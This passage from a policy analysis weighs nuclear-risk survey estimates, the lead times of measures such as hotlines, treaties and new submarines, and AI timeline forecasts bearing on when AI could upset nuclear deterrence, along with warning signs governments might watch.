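The best available source for r and c is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The median expert saw a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster saw a 1 percent chance. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year, so the table's r of 0.5 percent is twice the experts' figure and ten times the superforecasters'. That r could still be reasonable for nuclear war of any size, because the survey counted only very deadly events.

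The participants also estimated how much several policies would reduce the risk and how likely governments were to adopt them. In the table, the experts' median comes first and the superforecasters' second.

| Policy | Reduction in risk | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25%, 15% | 15%, 10% |
| Fail-safe reviews in all nuclear-armed states | 20%, 10% | 15%, 7% |
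| End of the US president's sole authority | 10%, 3% | 10%, 4% |

A fail-safe review with a one-year lead time would avert about 0.01 points if T is three, based on the superforecasters' figures. This is a twentieth of the amount in the timing table.

The value of campaigning for a measure also depends on how much the campaign raises the chance of adoption. The experts thought that $500 million of funding would raise that chance by 10 percentage points for a crisis network and 15 for fail-safe reviews. Multiplying each increase by the measure's reduction in risk gives 2.5 percent for the network and 3 percent for the reviews. The superforecasters' figures give 1.2 percent for the network and 0.3 percent for the reviews. Multiplying medians is crude, but it shows that a campaigner and a president could reasonably rank the same measures differently.

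Most participants thought that a US no-first-use policy would not change the risk. More surprisingly, the median participant also expected no change if missile submarines became easier to detect by 2030. Perhaps participants assumed that other weapons would still deter an attack, or that detection would not improve enough by then to matter. Either way, the result is a reason not to treat submarine detection as the only thing that determines T. The survey had very few participants from East Asia or Eastern Europe, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese or Russian experts would answer.

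Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found extraordinary uncertainty in numerical estimates of escalation, mostly because of deep disagreement about how escalation works, including which routes to nuclear use are most likely and whether anyone could control a war after the first nuclear strike. Someone who expects escalation through a misunderstanding will give hotlines a higher c than someone who expects a deliberate gamble. Small differences in the model's results therefore mean very little, but the difference between a lead time of months and one of ten years is large enough to take seriously.

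### Lead times and reversals

Past cases give a rough idea of how long each kind of measure takes.

| Measure | Precedent | Lead time | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential order | Bush takes bombers off alert, 1991 | Days, or months if staff need new procedures | About a day for the order, longer for training |
| Hotline between two states | Washington and Moscow, 1962–63 | Nine months | No time, since either side can stop answering |
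| No-first-use pledge | China, since 1964 | An afternoon to announce, years for rivals to believe | An afternoon |
| Fail-safe review and repairs | United States, 1990–97 | Up to seven years | Rarely necessary |
| Treaty limits on warheads | New START, 2009–18 | Nine years | Days for bombers, months or years for missiles |
| New class of submarine | Columbia class | At least 11 years for the first one | A decade or more to replace a cancelled class |

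Governments can complete a treaty much faster when both sides are willing. The United States and the Soviet Union resumed talks on medium-range missiles in 1985, signed a treaty in 1987 and by mid-1991 had destroyed all the missiles it covered. But if a government is hostile or divided, a treaty can take longer than any before it. Perry World House warns that polarised politics in democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could block a treaty or prevent governments from carrying one out. It adds that states like to keep their options open while they are still learning how to use a new technology.

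Slow measures often include parts that can be put in place sooner. New START's inspections, for example, started just two years after talks began. If T is five years, a government could negotiate for inspections and data exchanges first and treat lower limits as desirable but not essential.

Lead times also depend on effort, as the first Columbia-class submarine shows. By early 2026, the Navy's delivery target had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, and the remaining work looked likely to take about four more years. *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that managers raised wages, ran shifts around the clock and improved the supply of parts. By November, weekly output was nearly two and a half times its level at the start of the year, and delivery in 2028 looked possible again.

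That recovered perhaps two years, which is a lot for a shipyard, but building a new submarine is still a slow measure. Construction formally began in 2020, about a decade after the Navy started planning the class. Generous and colleagues give a finishing date of 2031, which appears to include the work between delivery and the first patrol. The other eleven submarines will follow in later years.

### How much time is left?

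On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

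Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

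Several simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they draw on overlapping evidence about the same few companies. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI would be contributing much less.

AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved one member's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, and the big revision followed in November. It is good practice to change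 a forecast as evidence arrives, but a government cannot redesign a ten-year submarine programme every quarter.

The condition about a slowdown may not hold either. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports, notes that Anthropic delayed training its next model in late November and that OpenAI then called for a slower pace without giving details. The group's earlier *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) also assumed that there would be no nuclear war. Because its dates depend on that assumption, they cannot show that nuclear war is unlikely.

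Even a correct AI forecast does not give T directly, because someone still has to build the sensors and interceptors. If AI surpasses human experts at the start of 2028 and a state then needs the three to five years that Pimpale allows for building missile defences, T would be about four to six years from now. It could be sooner if AI speeds up construction, or if hacking alone undermines a rival's command system. It could be 15 years or more away if armed forces adopt AI as slowly as Perry World House expects. The next table uses lead times from the precedents to show how many years each measure would work for.

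| Measure | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New presidential orders (3 months) | 1.75 | 4.75 | 14.75 |
| Hotline (9 months) | 1.25 | 4.25 | 14.25 |
| Treaty inspections (2 years) | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Treaty limits (9 years) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First of a new class of submarine (11 years) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

T also differs between measures. A hotline is useful for as long as two governments have something to negotiate, even if one is far stronger. A submarine is useful only until a rival can find it. A new class of submarines therefore has the longest lead time and, if AI makes submarines easier to find, one of the shortest useful lives. Submarines may stay hidden for decades, so they aren't necessarily a bad investment, but they are a poor response to an AI breakthrough that a government expects within five years.

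### Preparing now, acting on a warning sign

A government that doesn't know when AI will change the balance of power can do the slow part of a measure now and leave the final step until it sees a warning sign. Suppose a measure takes five years to put in place, and four of those years are spent on design, training and buying equipment. If the sign comes two years before the balance of power changes, a government that has finished preparing can have the measure in place a year before the change. If it waits for the sign before it starts preparing, the measure won't be ready until three years after the change.

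| Measure | What to prepare | When to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| More submarines on patrol | Extra crews and spare parts | A rival starts buying seabed sensors or underwater drones in large numbers |
| Netting and decoys for missile trucks | Materials stored near the garrisons | A rival launches many new radar satellites |
| A return to launch under attack, if a state has given it up | Written orders and yearly drills | The state's own trials show that AI can follow its submarines |
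| Launch notices between the United States and China | A draft agreement and a link between notification centres | Both leaders are willing to sign |

The last of these depends more on politics than on technology. A follow-up to the Shenzhen summit might produce only another statement, but it could produce more if officials had a finished draft ready.

Generous and colleagues also propose preparing weapons. They point out that the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy weapon options that lack the weaknesses of its present forces. Keeping several ready would make it harder for one breakthrough to remove the whole deterrent, but they accept that it could start an arms race. Rivals would find it hard to tell a reserve design from a new programme.

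The most useful warning signs come from a state's own tests. The US Navy has looked for ways to detect its own missile submarines since the Cold War, and it could give the same problem to AI with access to real sonar data. Generous and colleagues propose a broader search, in which AI agents at a national laboratory centre would look for military breakthroughs on the scale a rival might. If the agents found a new way to track submarines, the government would know the method was possible and might have time to respond before a rival used it, but it would not know whether a rival had already found it.

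Signs from abroad are harder to read. Interceptors in orbit are easy to see, but by the time they appear it is too late to start designing a submarine. A sudden stop in scientific publishing can also be a sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If papers on magnetic sensors or underwater lasers stopped appearing today, analysts would have a similar clue, though companies also keep research secret for commercial reasons.

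Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a country could redirect its computing power to a national purpose in an emergency. A sudden shift of much of a state's computing from commercial work to military research would itself be a sign. But they also ask whether AI will make important discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders can barely observe. If it does, the most dangerous advances might produce no sign.

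Forecasters can help decide which signs to watch. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* describes identifying the events that would come before a possible conflict and forecasting each one. One team produced forecasts within 12 hours during tensions between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. A team could apply the same method to AI at a slower pace, estimating every few months how likely each of a list of military and technical advances has become.

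The more harm a government would do by acting on a false sign, the stronger the evidence it should require. Sending another submarine to sea is cheap and easy to undo, so an unusual order for seabed sensors might be enough evidence. Returning to a policy of launch under attack would bring back the danger of starting a war by mistake, so a government should want strong evidence from its own trials first.

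Rivals will also be watching for signs, and may mistake these steps for preparations to attack. A government could reduce that danger by announcing in calm times what it would do if, say, a rival put hundreds of sensors near its submarine patrol areas. The announcement might even discourage the rival from deploying them. But it would also reveal which technology the government feared most, so it would be safer to describe the response in detail and the trigger only in general terms.
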